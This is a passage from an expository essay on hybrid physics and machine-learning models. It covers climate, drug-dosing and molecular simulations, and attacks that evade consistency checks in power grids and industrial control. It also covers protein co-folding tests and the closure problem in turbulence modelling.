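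Medicine offers a different kind of shift, because a doctor may want to know what would happen at a dose that similar patients have never received. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, built a hybrid for such questions. In simplified notation, it is

dX/dt = f(X) + f̂(X) + [g(X) + ĝ(X)] · u(t)

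X is the state of the system, such as the amount of a drug in different tissues, and u is the intervention, such as the infusion rate. Experts specify f and g, and networks supply the corrections f̂ and ĝ. The model separates what happens without treatment from the effect of the treatment.

The simpler experiment uses a pendulum that is really a heavy swinging cylinder, but the physics component models it as a point mass on a string. The models were trained on constant torques from 10 to 12 units, then also tested on torques from 12.5 to 13.5. The hybrid and a pure network were about equally accurate within the training range. Both became less accurate outside it, but the hybrid's accuracy fell less. The point-mass equations alone were the least accurate in this comparison.

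The other experiment involves choosing the total dose of propofol, a common anaesthetic, that brings its concentration in the brain, where it acts, closest to a target. For the physics component, Meir and colleagues used the Schnider model, which divides the body into three compartments and comes from a study of 24 healthy adults. They took the age, sex, weight and height of 12,155 patients from a hospital database, but generated the drug concentrations with the Eleveld model, which is based on data from about 1,000 people. They trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less.

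| Test patients | Lowest dosing error | Highest dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training set | Pure network | Physics alone |
| Over 60 or with an index over 30 | Hybrid | Physics alone |
| Over 60 and with an index over 30 | Hybrid | Pure network |

The pure network did best in conditions like those it was trained on and worst in those furthest from them, as advocates of hybrid models would predict. However, several features of the design favoured the hybrid. The Schnider and Eleveld models share the same compartments and differ mainly in how the transfer rates depend on the patient, so the built-in physics had the right structure but the wrong parameter values. The Schnider model was also based on 24 adults aged 26 to 81, so the physics component already drew on an age range that included patients over 60, who were absent from the networks' training data.

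The form of the equation also gives the hybrid an advantage. For a given state, the rate of change is linear in u, as it is for the real pendulum and the simulated patients. Even with poor equations for f and g, a hybrid would still extrapolate to a stronger torque along a straight line, whereas nothing constrained the pure network to do so. Separating this effect from that of the pendulum equations would require a pure network with the same linear structure. Both experiments simulate their outcomes, so they show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not yet that it would choose better doses for real patients.

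### A warmer climate

A climate model has to predict conditions that nobody has recorded. Beucler and colleagues, whose network for cloud processes conserves energy and water almost exactly, warn that this does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training set, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate. The energy balance fixes only a column's total, so the network can still put the heating at the wrong height. Beucler and colleagues also note that constraints did improve generalisation in earlier work on simple, idealised flows. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a constraint removes a smaller share of the error as the number of outputs grows.

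An alternative, called climate-invariant learning, is to change the inputs so that they keep the same range in a warmer climate. Humidity is the easiest example. Saturated air contains about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, or 31% more after four degrees (1.07⁴ − 1), so the moistest tropical air lies well outside the network's training range. Relative humidity, the vapour as a share of the maximum possible, still runs from 0 to about 100%. Using it as the input helps only if clouds respond to it in the same way in both climates, which is an empirical assumption that no conservation law implies.

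NeuralGCM, from Google Research, builds in much more physics. It is a general circulation model, a simulation of the whole atmosphere on a grid. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) kept a conventional solver for the large-scale motion of the air under gravity and the Earth's rotation. They replaced the rest of the model, including its treatment of clouds, radiation and rain, with a neural network. The network takes in one vertical column of air at a time, uses the same weights for every column and returns rates of change, which the solver combines with its own.

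Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM's network and solver together. During training, they compared its forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model, and gradually lengthened the forecasts from 6 hours to as much as 5 days. For the first one to three days, NeuralGCM and GraphCast, a pure network, had the lowest errors of the models they compared. A version of NeuralGCM that produces many forecasts with random variations had lower errors than the European weather centre's equivalent for almost all variables over 15 days.

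When versions of NeuralGCM and GraphCast trained on data up to 2017 were tested on weather from 2018 to 2022, GraphCast's errors tended to increase with the number of years since training, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. However, five years of climate change is a small shift, and the two models differ in many ways besides NeuralGCM's physics solver.

*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024), the journal version of the paper, describes a larger shift in conditions, using simulations with artificially warmed seas. NeuralGCM doesn't simulate the ocean, so the modeller must supply sea surface temperatures. With seas 1 or 2 K warmer, the simulated atmosphere showed some of the changes that climate scientists consider robust. At 4 K, the response diverged from their expectations. The simulations with warmer seas also drifted over time.

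The column design may explain this. A column over a mid-latitude sea that has warmed by 2 K resembles a present-day column somewhat nearer the equator, so the network has probably trained on similar cases. With 4 K of warming, the warmest tropical columns have no present-day counterpart. The solver's equations still hold there, but the network has to extrapolate the effects of clouds and radiation.

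Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, repeated the experiment with a later version of NeuralGCM. They ran three 36-year simulations at each of two levels of sea warming, 2 and 4 K, and 20 one-year simulations at each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 K. Natural year-to-year variation rarely exceeds 2 K in most regions, so they regard 3 and 4 K as outside the training distribution. This time, the changes in global mean temperature and rainfall and the main changes in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, were similar to those in conventional climate models. The warming at upper levels and the circulation of the stratosphere still differed.

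This is better than the 2024 result, but it is a fairly lenient test. The experiment sets the seas 4 K warmer, which forces the air above them to warm too, so a plausible global temperature reveals little about the network. The details at higher levels depend more on what the network has learned, and the differences appeared there. Chen and colleagues also had to judge the model against other models, because there are no observations of such a climate. They did not run a pure network through the same experiment. Zhang and Merlis (2025), whose work they describe, think the solver plays an important role in constraining NeuralGCM's response at 2 K.

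Comparisons with a model that lacks such a solver exist for the recent past, but their results are mixed. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025), ACE2, a network that emulates the atmosphere without solving the equations of motion, was 0.35 K colder than ERA5 on average. Its temperature pattern was closer to that of 15 to 20 years earlier, and the bias was largest in the regions and seasons that have warmed most. This would be expected if training pulls a network towards the average climate in its data, which here centred on about 1975.

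Yet *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) found that ACE2 reproduced the warming of the mid-latitude troposphere better than NeuralGCM did. This may be because ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. A relevant input can therefore matter more than a correct equation, at least for trends within the period the data cover.

### Errors that feed back into the model

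A component can be accurate at every single step and still ruin a long simulation. Let e be the error in the model's state after n steps. Each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error ε, so

eₙ₊₁ = a·eₙ + ε

The single store with k = 20 days loses a twentieth of its contents each day, so a = 0.95 in daily steps. If the network adds an error of 0.1 mm a day, the accumulated error levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 mm. With a = 1, it reaches 10 mm after 100 days and keeps growing at the same rate. With a = 1.05, it reaches 261 mm over the same 100 days. All three models get the same score on a test that starts every step from measured data, because each adds 0.1 mm of new error per step.

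With a network in the loop, ε does not stay constant either. The accumulated error moves the state away from the training distribution, where the network is less accurate, and the larger errors move it further. Kochkov and colleagues identify this as a weakness of earlier hybrid climate models, in which modellers trained the network separately before inserting it into the simulation. Training on forecasts of several days, as they did, exposes the network to the effects of its own errors but does not reveal slow ones. A spurious warming of 0.01 K a day adds up to 0.05 K over five days, which is easy to miss among ordinary forecast errors, but to 3.65 K over a year.

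A conservation law can limit such growth if it is combined with a bound on the stored quantities. In a closed system with 200 mm of water and no negative stores, no store can exceed 200 mm, whatever the network predicts. If stores could be negative, one could reach 1,000 mm while another fell to −800 mm, and the total would still be 200 mm.

NeuralGCM shows how hard stability is to achieve. In the 2024 experiments, which used observed sea temperatures, 35 of 37 two-year simulations finished without a numerical failure. At a coarser resolution, 22 of 37 forty-year simulations finished without one. The simulations at each resolution used the same trained model and differed only in their starting dates.

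The later version is much more stable. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* that all 37 of their twenty-year simulations ran to the end, as did all but one of their 732 simulations lasting 22 years. They trained this version on satellite measurements of rain and added a form of completion, in which a separate network predicts the rain and the column's water budget then determines the evaporation. In the original version, the network determined only the difference between rain and evaporation. Any change it made to the water in a column counted as one or the other, so the budget always closed and did not limit what the network could predict.

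It is hard to tell how much the constraints contributed to the stability. Yuval and colleagues specifically credit better multi-year runs to a change that gave the network more freedom, by letting it alter the surface pressure as well. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above each square metre, so a network that alters it can create or destroy air. Chen and colleagues, following the model's documentation, removed part of this freedom by fixing the global mean surface pressure, which fixes the total mass of the atmosphere. (Strictly, only the mass of dry air is conserved, but water vapour makes up just a quarter of a percent of the total.) They did this to improve numerical stability, but do not report how many runs failed with and without the fix.

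The stability may come from selection rather than from the built-in physics. Yuval and colleagues trained about 50 to 100 models, with different settings and random starts, and chose the most stable. They expect that producing another equally stable model would require training tens of models. Whether a model trained on short runs stays stable over long ones evidently depends partly on chance, even with the equations of motion built in.

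### Forces that create energy

Molecular simulation gives a clearer comparison, because researchers can train the same network with and without the constraint. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and repeats. If a model derives the forces from an energy, they cannot create energy on a closed path. Some recent models predict the forces directly, because calculating the energy's derivatives makes each prediction take two to three times as much computation.

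Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, trained both kinds of model on liquid water. The direct model's forces had an average error about 30% larger than those of the energy-based model, which looks like a tolerable price for the speed. To measure how far the forces depart from any possible energy, they looked at the table of derivatives J, which gives the change in each force when each atom moves. For energy-based forces this table is symmetric. The share of the asymmetric part,

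λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

lies between 0 and 1, and for their direct model it was only 0.004.

In a simulation of isolated water, this small asymmetry heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, or 0.0035 degrees per half-femtosecond step. At that rate, water that starts at 300 K would pass its normal boiling point after about ten picoseconds, and useful simulations often last a hundred times as long. ORB, a general-purpose direct model that had not been trained on this dataset, heated the water ten times faster. With the energy-based model, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value.

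Energy conservation explains the difference. If the sum of kinetic and potential energy is constant and the potential energy has a minimum, then the kinetic energy has a maximum, and so does the temperature. This limit is useful only if the learned potential energy has no false, very deep minimum into which the atoms could fall.

Bigi and colleagues found that adding a thermostat did not fully correct the direct model's errors. A thermostat, which simulations often include, is an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. With a thermostat that acts on each atom separately, a gentle setting left the water 12.8 degrees too hot. A strong setting corrected the temperature but slowed the diffusion of the molecules by a factor of about five, which cancelled the model's gain in speed and distorted every property that depends on time. A thermostat that acts only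 on the total kinetic energy kept the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target, but the oxygen atoms were 9.9 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4.4 degrees too cold.

They also rescaled the velocities to keep the total energy constant, but large distortions remained. The hard constraint on the total was therefore much less useful than the energy-based forces, although both conserve energy. Rescaling corrects one number per step, whereas deriving the forces from an energy restricts how every force can vary with every position.

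Their remedy is to train a single network to predict both an energy and direct forces. The simulation uses the direct forces at every step and corrects them with the energy-based forces at every eighth step. If an energy-based step takes twice as long as a direct one, the average time per step should rise by (2 − 1)/8, or about 12%. In practice the simulation was about 20% slower than with direct forces alone, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation. Training can also be shortened by starting with direct forces and switching to energy-based ones at the end.

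Bigi and colleagues accept that some symmetries can be learned instead of imposed as hard constraints. Models can learn rotational symmetry from rotated copies of the training data, and the small violations that remain have a negligible or easily controlled effect. Energy conservation is harder to teach this way because it concerns the derivatives of the forces, and transforming the inputs cannot produce it. Bigi and colleagues expect larger datasets and better networks to reduce the heating.

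### Where a gain was measured

The tests support different conclusions for different constraints:

| Built-in physics | New condition | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water balance and HBV's stores | Floods above the training range | LSTM | No clear difference in error, but no ceiling on the flow |
| Approximate pendulum equations | Stronger torques | Pure network | Lower error, in simulated data |
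| Three-compartment drug model | Older and heavier patients | Pure network | Lower dosing error, in simulated data |
| Equations of air motion | Weather up to five years after training | GraphCast | No clear growth in error with time |
| Equations of air motion | Recent warming trends | ACE2 | Worse in the mid-latitude troposphere |
| Equations of air motion | Seas 4 K warmer | Physics-based models | Broadly similar response, gain over a pure network unknown |
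| Forces derived from an energy | Long simulations of water | Direct forces | No runaway heating |

The last gain is the best supported, and it concerns long runs under familiar conditions. In new conditions, the gains came from equations that describe how the system changes and that were nearly right in the new range. Conserving a total has no comparable record of helping in new conditions, and Beucler and colleagues expressly warn against relying on it to do so for the climate network with 218 outputs. Most of the favourable comparisons are between models that differ in more than their physics, so only ablations, which remove one part at a time, could show what caused a gain.

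## Does built-in physics make a model harder to deceive?

A physical constraint exposes only false information that violates it, so how much it protects a model depends on how the false information arises.

Misleading patterns in the training data often deceive a model without anyone intending it. If every flood in a river's record came in winter, a network may learn to predict floods from low temperatures and then miss a flood caused by a summer storm. Enforcing the water balance would not prevent this, because a low predicted flow can satisfy it as well as a high one.

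In other cases an attacker deliberately makes a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, chosen because it causes a large error in the output. An attacker who doesn't know the constraints will probably violate them by accident, but one who does can look for a change that satisfies them all.

### Three meters

Suppose two pipes join into one. Meters measure the flows x₁ and x₂ in the two pipes and the total x₁ + x₂ after the junction, and the correct readings z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 10, 5 and 15. If someone changes the first reading to 12, the readings no longer balance, and the residual z₁ + z₂ − z₃ is 2 instead of 0.

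If the attacker also changes the last reading, the meters show 12, 5 and 17, and the residual is 0 again. No check that uses only this balance can detect the change, because real flows of 12 and 5 would produce the same three readings. The constraint helps by forcing an attacker to alter two meters consistently instead of one.

The balance also doesn't show which reading is false. If the meters read 12, 5 and 15, the first or second could equally be 2 too high, or the third 2 too low.

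Real meters are imprecise, so the check needs a tolerance. If each meter has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √3 = 0.87. An alarm threshold of 1.7 gives a false alarm in about 5% of cases. An attacker who changes a single meter by 1 would trigger the alarm only about one time in five.

Enforcing the balance can even hide the evidence. A projection layer turns 12, 5 and 15 into 11.3, 4.3 and 15.7, which balance but are all wrong. The corrected values have a residual of zero, so the check has to use the values from before the correction.

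### Changes that satisfy every equation

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the general case. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the grid from many meters, using the linear model

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown quantities, z the list of m readings and e the meters' random errors. The matrix H depends on the layout and electrical properties of the grid. For the three meters, its rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The usual estimate is a weighted least-squares fit, in which the matrix W gives more weight to the more precise meters:

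x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The control centre raises an alarm if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold. Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate shifts by exactly c, and the residual stays the same. In the three-meter network, c = (2, 0) gives Hc = (2, 0, 2), which changes the readings from 10, 5, 15 to 12, 5, 17. A stricter threshold does not help, because readings that passed the check before the change still pass it afterwards. In the earlier decomposition, the attacker adds only the part of the error that cannot be detected with the equations.

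The attack is difficult to carry out because the attacker must know H, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes whenever operators take equipment out of service. The attacker must also alter every reading for which Hc is not zero, and many of the meters are in physically protected places. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice anomalies, and that their linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids.

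An operator can defend against this attack by protecting meters, because the attacker can't alter a protected meter's reading, so its entry in Hc must be zero. Protecting only the first meter forces c₁ = 0, but the attacker can still add the same amount to the second and third readings. Protecting any two of the three meters forces c = 0 and rules out the attack. In a larger network, the protected meters are enough if their readings alone determine the whole state. Bobba and colleagues (2010), cited by Liu and colleagues, derived a lower bound on the number of meters that need protection.

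An independent measurement also helps because it adds a row to H, so the attacker has another reading to alter. Kosut and colleagues (2010) instead used prior knowledge of which states are likely. A flow of 12 may satisfy the balance and still be implausible for that pipe at that time of day.

### False inputs to a hybrid model

In a hybrid model, the constraint usually applies to the outputs, so a prediction can satisfy it even when the inputs are false. The single store is at least hard to manipulate when k is constant at 20 days. Adding 3 mm to the rain record raises the predicted flow by 0.15 mm a day, and this error then fades as the store drains.

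If a network sets k, a small change in the weather data could have a much larger effect. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues allowed k to range from 1 to 500. With k in days and 100 mm in the store, the flow could be anything from 0.2 to 100 mm a day, and the water balance would hold in every case. Restricting k to between 10 and 40 days would limit the flow to between 2.5 and 10 mm a day, which the conservation law does not do.

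A hard constraint can also make a model easier to deceive. If evaporation, flow and the change in storage must add up to the recorded rain, 3 mm of false rain adds 3 mm to their total. Rain missing from the record may have caused errors in the hybrid river model in Oregon in the same way.

An attacker could instead alter the physics component. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) examines this for networks with physics in their training loss, where someone could corrupt the equation's coefficients or boundary conditions. In the single store, changing k from 20 to 25 days lowers the flow from 5 to 4 mm a day. The output satisfies the altered equation exactly, so a low residual is no evidence that the equation is right.

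### An attacker who doesn't allow for the rules

An older experiment shows how much extra knowledge can help when the attacker doesn't account for it. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) used logical rules about road signs instead of physics. Their main network recognised the sign, and other models detected its shape, colour and content. A probabilistic model then combined these results with rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon".

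The main network alone was right on 5% of stop signs with physical alterations, and the full system was right on 87.5%. Both were right on every unaltered sign. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only about 40 test images. A network trained specifically on partly covered signs reached 90% without the rules and 100% with them.

They also tested digital attacks, which could change every pixel by up to a fixed number of brightness levels:

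| Largest change per pixel | Main network alone | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

The rules improved accuracy at every strength of attack but reduced it by about one percentage point on unaltered images. However, the attacks in the table used knowledge of the main network only and were not designed to deceive the other detectors, so they correspond to changing one of the three meters and leaving the others alone. In separate tests, the attacker worked from an imitation of the main network or of the whole system.

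Gürel and colleagues' theory has a similar limit. In a simplified case with n supporting detectors for each of two types of rule, they prove that the accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is the rate at which a detector is right when its rule should apply and ε is its rate of false detections. With α − ε = 0.5 and n = 8, this gives 98%. But the proof assumes that, for a given sign, the detectors make independent errors. An attack that deceives the shape and colour detectors at the same time breaks this assumption, and adding more detectors of the same kind may not help.

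### How much harm an undetected attack can do

Research on industrial control has dealt more directly with attackers who know the physics. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied checks that predict the next sensor reading and compare it with the actual one. For a water tank with level h and base area A, the prediction is a mass balance much like that of the single store:

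hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (Q_in − Q_out)/A

where the flows are volumes per time step.

Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model, the check and the alarm threshold, and who always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so it can't be used to compare checks. They instead measured how far an undetected attacker could push the system in a given time. They compared this with the average time between false alarms, since any check looks safe if it raises the alarm constantly.

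Most earlier studies used stateless tests, which judge each residual separately. Suppose such a test predicts each level from the previous reading and raises an alarm if the new reading differs from the prediction by more than 5 mm. With one reading per second, an attacker can add 5 mm of error every second without raising an alarm, so the error reaches 30 cm in a minute.

A stateful test accumulates the residuals:

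Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold. δ is an allowance for ordinary noise. Once S has reached the threshold, the attacker can add only δ at each step without setting off the alarm. If the threshold is 5 mm and δ is 0.1 mm, building up a hidden error of 30 cm takes about 50 minutes.

Urbina and colleagues tested both approaches on a small but real water treatment plant. The controller closed the tank's inlet when the water was 30 cm below the point of overflow. With the stateless test, undetected attacks could spill water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The stateful test could prevent a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

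A second experiment, on water acidity, shows that an ordinary test can be misleading. A simple linear model with the stateful test detected every attack in a first round of trials. But an attacker who knew the model could bring the pH below 5, where the acid damages membranes and pipes, in less than three minutes, even when the check used a more detailed linear model. With a nonlinear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes, but none of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely.

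An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can avoid even these limits. Urbina and colleagues point out that such an attacker can keep the residual at zero, apart from noise, while driving the plant to any unsafe state. For a system that changes over time, this attack is the equivalent of adding Hc to a set of readings.

### Physics and neural networks under attack

The most informative test would attack the same network with and without a built-in constraint, but such comparisons appear to be rare. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), which studies attacks on models of nuclear cooling systems, notes that earlier research on physics-informed learning mostly used adversarial methods to improve training, not to test whether an attacker could deceive the trained model.

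One of the exceptions it cites built Lyapunov stability into a neural differential equation, which guarantees that small disturbances don't grow. This made the model more robust to white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the network's weights. Stability directly limits how much a disturbance can affect the result, so this gain is not evidence that a conservation law would have the same effect. With four conservation laws and 218 outputs, as in the climate network, an attacker can still change the outputs in 214 independent ways without violating any law.

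*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) compares a conventional physics solver with a neural operator, a network that learns to map a function, such as boundary conditions, to the solution of a differential equation. When both receive the same slightly altered input, the solver's answer hardly changes, while the network's can become badly wrong. This is a reason to keep the solver, but a hybrid may still pass the altered input through a network first.

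A third study, *StablePDENet* (2026), trains a physics-informed operator on the worst perturbations it can find among physically admissible inputs. This is sensible because a separate check could already reject inputs that violate the physics.

### Altered proteins

A different test, from protein research, changes the input so much that the prediction should change too. Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. They learn mainly from experimentally determined structures and may pick up misleading patterns from this ordinary data. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 2,600 structures released after the training data ended and concluded that the models largely memorise ligand positions.

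In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the proteins themselves. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP in place. Another used bulky phenylalanine, which fills the pocket. A third used amino acids with contrasting size and polarity.

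AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still favoured the original pocket, in some cases with overlapping atoms. The training data included CDK2 with ATP, but three of the four models also kept the ligand in place in a MEK1 complex that was not in the training data.

Masters and colleagues then tested only AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes, using the same three alterations. For the unaltered proteins, 78% of its high-confidence predictions placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position. After the alterations, 42% to 52% still placed it that close to the original position.

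In physics-based molecular simulations of CDK2, the probability that ATP was in the pocket was 0.61 for the original protein, 0.42 with glycine, and zero for the other two altered versions. A model that leaves ATP in place in the glycine test may therefore be right, so that test is much weaker evidence than it looks.

The simulations also complicate a test in which Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time to weaken its binding. Chai-1 moved the molecule out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which they count as the expected response. But in the simulation, the probability of binding was still 0.81 after the first group and dropped to 0.06 only after the second. A model can therefore appear sensitive to the physics even when it predicts the loss of binding too early.

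The clearest failure involves electric charge. ATP is negatively charged and binds to a positively charged pocket. Masters and colleagues replaced its phosphate groups with positively charged ones. The pocket should repel the altered ligand, and the simulations showed no binding. But AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket only when the charge was highest, and the other two models hardly moved it.

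Masters and colleagues suggest that the models' inputs explain much of this. Besides the protein's sequence, the models receive related sequences and known structures from databases. Searching with the altered sequence probably returns the same ones, so much of the input stays the same.

These models may still have learned some physics. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, found that Boltz-2, a later model, can generate physically plausible changes of shape but is biased towards crystal-like structures near the training data. He concluded that the model had both learned physics and memorised examples. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) also reports conflicting evidence. In one study, mutations in the binding site did not change Boltz-2's scores, but in another the model did not repeat an error that was in its training data.

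*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 predicted the measured effects of mutations with limited accuracy, particularly when a single mutation strongly changed the structure.

### What steering corrects

The developers of the Boltz models have since added physics to the prediction step. The models start from random atomic positions and refine them gradually, and steering pushes this process away from physically impossible structures. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* describes the target as

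p(x) ∝ p_θ(x) · exp(−λE(x))

where p_θ(x) is the probability that the network assigns to a structure x, E(x) is a penalty and λ sets its strength. The penalty addresses overlapping chains, atoms that are too close together, wrong bond lengths and angles, wrong stereochemistry (such as a mirror-image arrangement of atoms) and flat rings that the model has bent. It is a soft constraint, but one that acts while the model is in use.

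The formula also shows what steering cannot do. For two candidate structures A and B,

p(A)/p(B) = [p_θ(A)/p_θ(B)] · exp(−λ[E(A) − E(B)])

If neither structure has any of these faults, the penalties are equal and the network's ratio doesn't change, so if the network ranked the wrong pocket higher, that pocket will still rank higher. In the test with reversed charges, Masters and colleagues saw no overlapping atoms or distorted geometry in any prediction, so a penalty on these faults would have had little or nothing to correct.

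Steering can also favour the wrong structure. Suppose the network gives the correct position a probability of 80% and an incorrect one 20%, but the correct one has a slight clash (λE = 2) and the incorrect one has none. The weights become 0.8 × e⁻² = 0.11 and 0.2, so the correct position's probability falls to 35%. Correcting the clash without changing the overall position would have been better.

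According to *Boltz-2*, the paper that introduced the later model, steering makes structures more plausible without reducing accuracy. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) gives two examples where steering may have done harm. In both, the steered version, Boltz-2x, produced a physically plausible but incorrect binding position. These examples were chosen to illustrate a competing method, so they do not show how often this happens. Boltz-2 also took 1.7 to 2.1 times as long to run with steering as without it.

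A physically valid structure also does not guarantee a correct estimate of how strongly the ligand binds. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* compared Boltz-2's estimates with physics-based calculations for two large sets of molecules. The correlation was weak to moderate overall and absent among the top 100 compounds, where a drug developer most needs the ranking to be right.

The competing method projects the atoms onto a physically valid arrangement and adds less than 1% to the running time. In the same two examples, it made the structures valid and left the error of the best prediction unchanged, at 0.31 ångströms for one protein and 1.37 for the other.

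## Why are the constraints so hard to write down completely?

The steering in the Boltz models separates overlapping atoms because its developers wrote a penalty for overlap. They wrote no penalty for placing a ligand in a pocket that should repel it, so steering does not correct that error. Any constrained model has the same weakness, because its constraints exclude only the errors that someone has described.

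A list of constraints can fall short in four ways. An equation that holds for each patch of soil or parcel of air may not hold for the averages that the model uses. The list may lack a law that the model needs. Measurements of water may violate a law that the water itself obeys. Experts may leave out a condition because it seems obvious to them.

### Counting what remains free

Each independent linear equation removes one direction in which the outputs can vary. The climate network of Beucler and colleagues has 218 outputs and four conservation laws, so its outputs can still vary in 214 independent directions. Each column of air has 30 levels, so there are 29 independent ways to put heat at the wrong level without changing the column's total, and another 29 for water vapour.

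A bound restricts a variable's values without removing a direction. For example, precipitation can't be negative, but it can still vary, so the number of directions stays at 214.

The equations for fluids and heat determine the motion of every cloud, and a modeller who could solve them at every point would not need a learned component. The constraints are hard to write down completely because the network works with averages over large columns of air.

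### What averaging leaves out

Suppose the outflow from each patch of land in a basin grows with the square of its storage, Q = S²/c, with c = 2,000 mm·days. If every patch holds 100 mm, the river receives 5 mm a day. If half the patches hold 50 mm and the other half 150 mm, the mean storage is still 100 mm, but the outflow is (1.25 + 11.25)/2 = 6.25 mm a day. Although the equation is exact for each patch, applying it to the basin's mean storage would still give 5 mm a day, which is too low.

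Let M be the mean storage and V the variance of storage between patches. The mean of S² is M² + V, so if rain P falls evenly and nothing evaporates,

dM/dt = P − (M² + V)/c

The equation for the average now contains V, which the average does not determine. One can derive an equation for V as well:

dV/dt = −(2/c)(2MV + T)

But this contains T, the mean cubed deviation from M. The equation for T involves fourth powers, and so on without end, which is called the closure problem. The modeller has to stop at some point and estimate the remaining unknown from the averages, using a formula called a closure.

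The water balance is linear, so it still holds after averaging. Rain equals outflow plus the change in storage for the basin as a whole. A model can therefore enforce conservation exactly and still predict the wrong outflow.

Fluids have the same problem because their equations of motion contain products of velocities. If the wind blows at 1 m/s in one half of a grid cell and at 3 m/s in the other, the mean speed is 2 m/s. The mean of the squares is 5, but the square of the mean is 4. The difference of 1 m²/s² is the subgrid stress, which represents how eddies too small for the grid affect the larger flow. A weather or ocean model needs a closure for it.

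### A closure that moved no energy

In *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure* (2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in February 2026), Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh used an algorithm to search for a better closure. They studied two-dimensional turbulence, a common simplified model of the atmosphere and ocean. They simulated four cases in full detail and averaged the results onto coarser grids to get the true stress. The algorithm then selected from 930 candidate terms to build a short formula for this stress, using only 100 snapshots for training. The resulting equation fills the same gap in the physics that a network would.

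When the algorithm had to match only the stress, it found the formula that earlier studies had also found:

τᵢⱼ = (Δ²/12) · Σₖ (∂uᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂uⱼ/∂xₖ)

where u is the averaged velocity and Δ the width of the averaging filter. The pattern of this stress has a correlation above 0.9 with the true one. Yet every simulation that used the formula became unstable, in all four cases and at every resolution. Jakhar had worked on an earlier study that traced the instability to the exchange of energy between large and small eddies, which the formula sets to zero. In real turbulence, energy passes in both directions.

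A short calculation confirms the zero. Write the velocity gradients as ∂u₁/∂x₁ = a, ∂u₁/∂x₂ = b and ∂u₂/∂x₁ = d. The fluid is incompressible, so ∂u₂/∂x₂ = −a. Apart from the factor Δ²/12, the formula gives

τ₁₁ = a² + b², τ₂₂ = a² + d², τ₁₂ = a(d − b)

The rate at which the large eddies lose energy to the small ones is

−[τ₁₁a + τ₁₂(b + d) − τ₂₂a] = −[a(b² − d²) + a(d² − b²)] = 0

This holds at every point of every two-dimensional incompressible flow, so a formula can match the stress closely and still get the energy completely wrong.

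Jakhar and colleagues then required the formula to also reproduce the energy transfer in both directions. The algorithm added one term, which contains second derivatives of the velocity, and the correlation with the true stress rose to about 0.99. Simulations were now stable if the grid was fine enough to capture about 80% of the enstrophy (half the squared vorticity, a measure of how much the fluid rotates). They also reproduced the frequency of extreme vorticity, the counterpart of severe storms in such a model.

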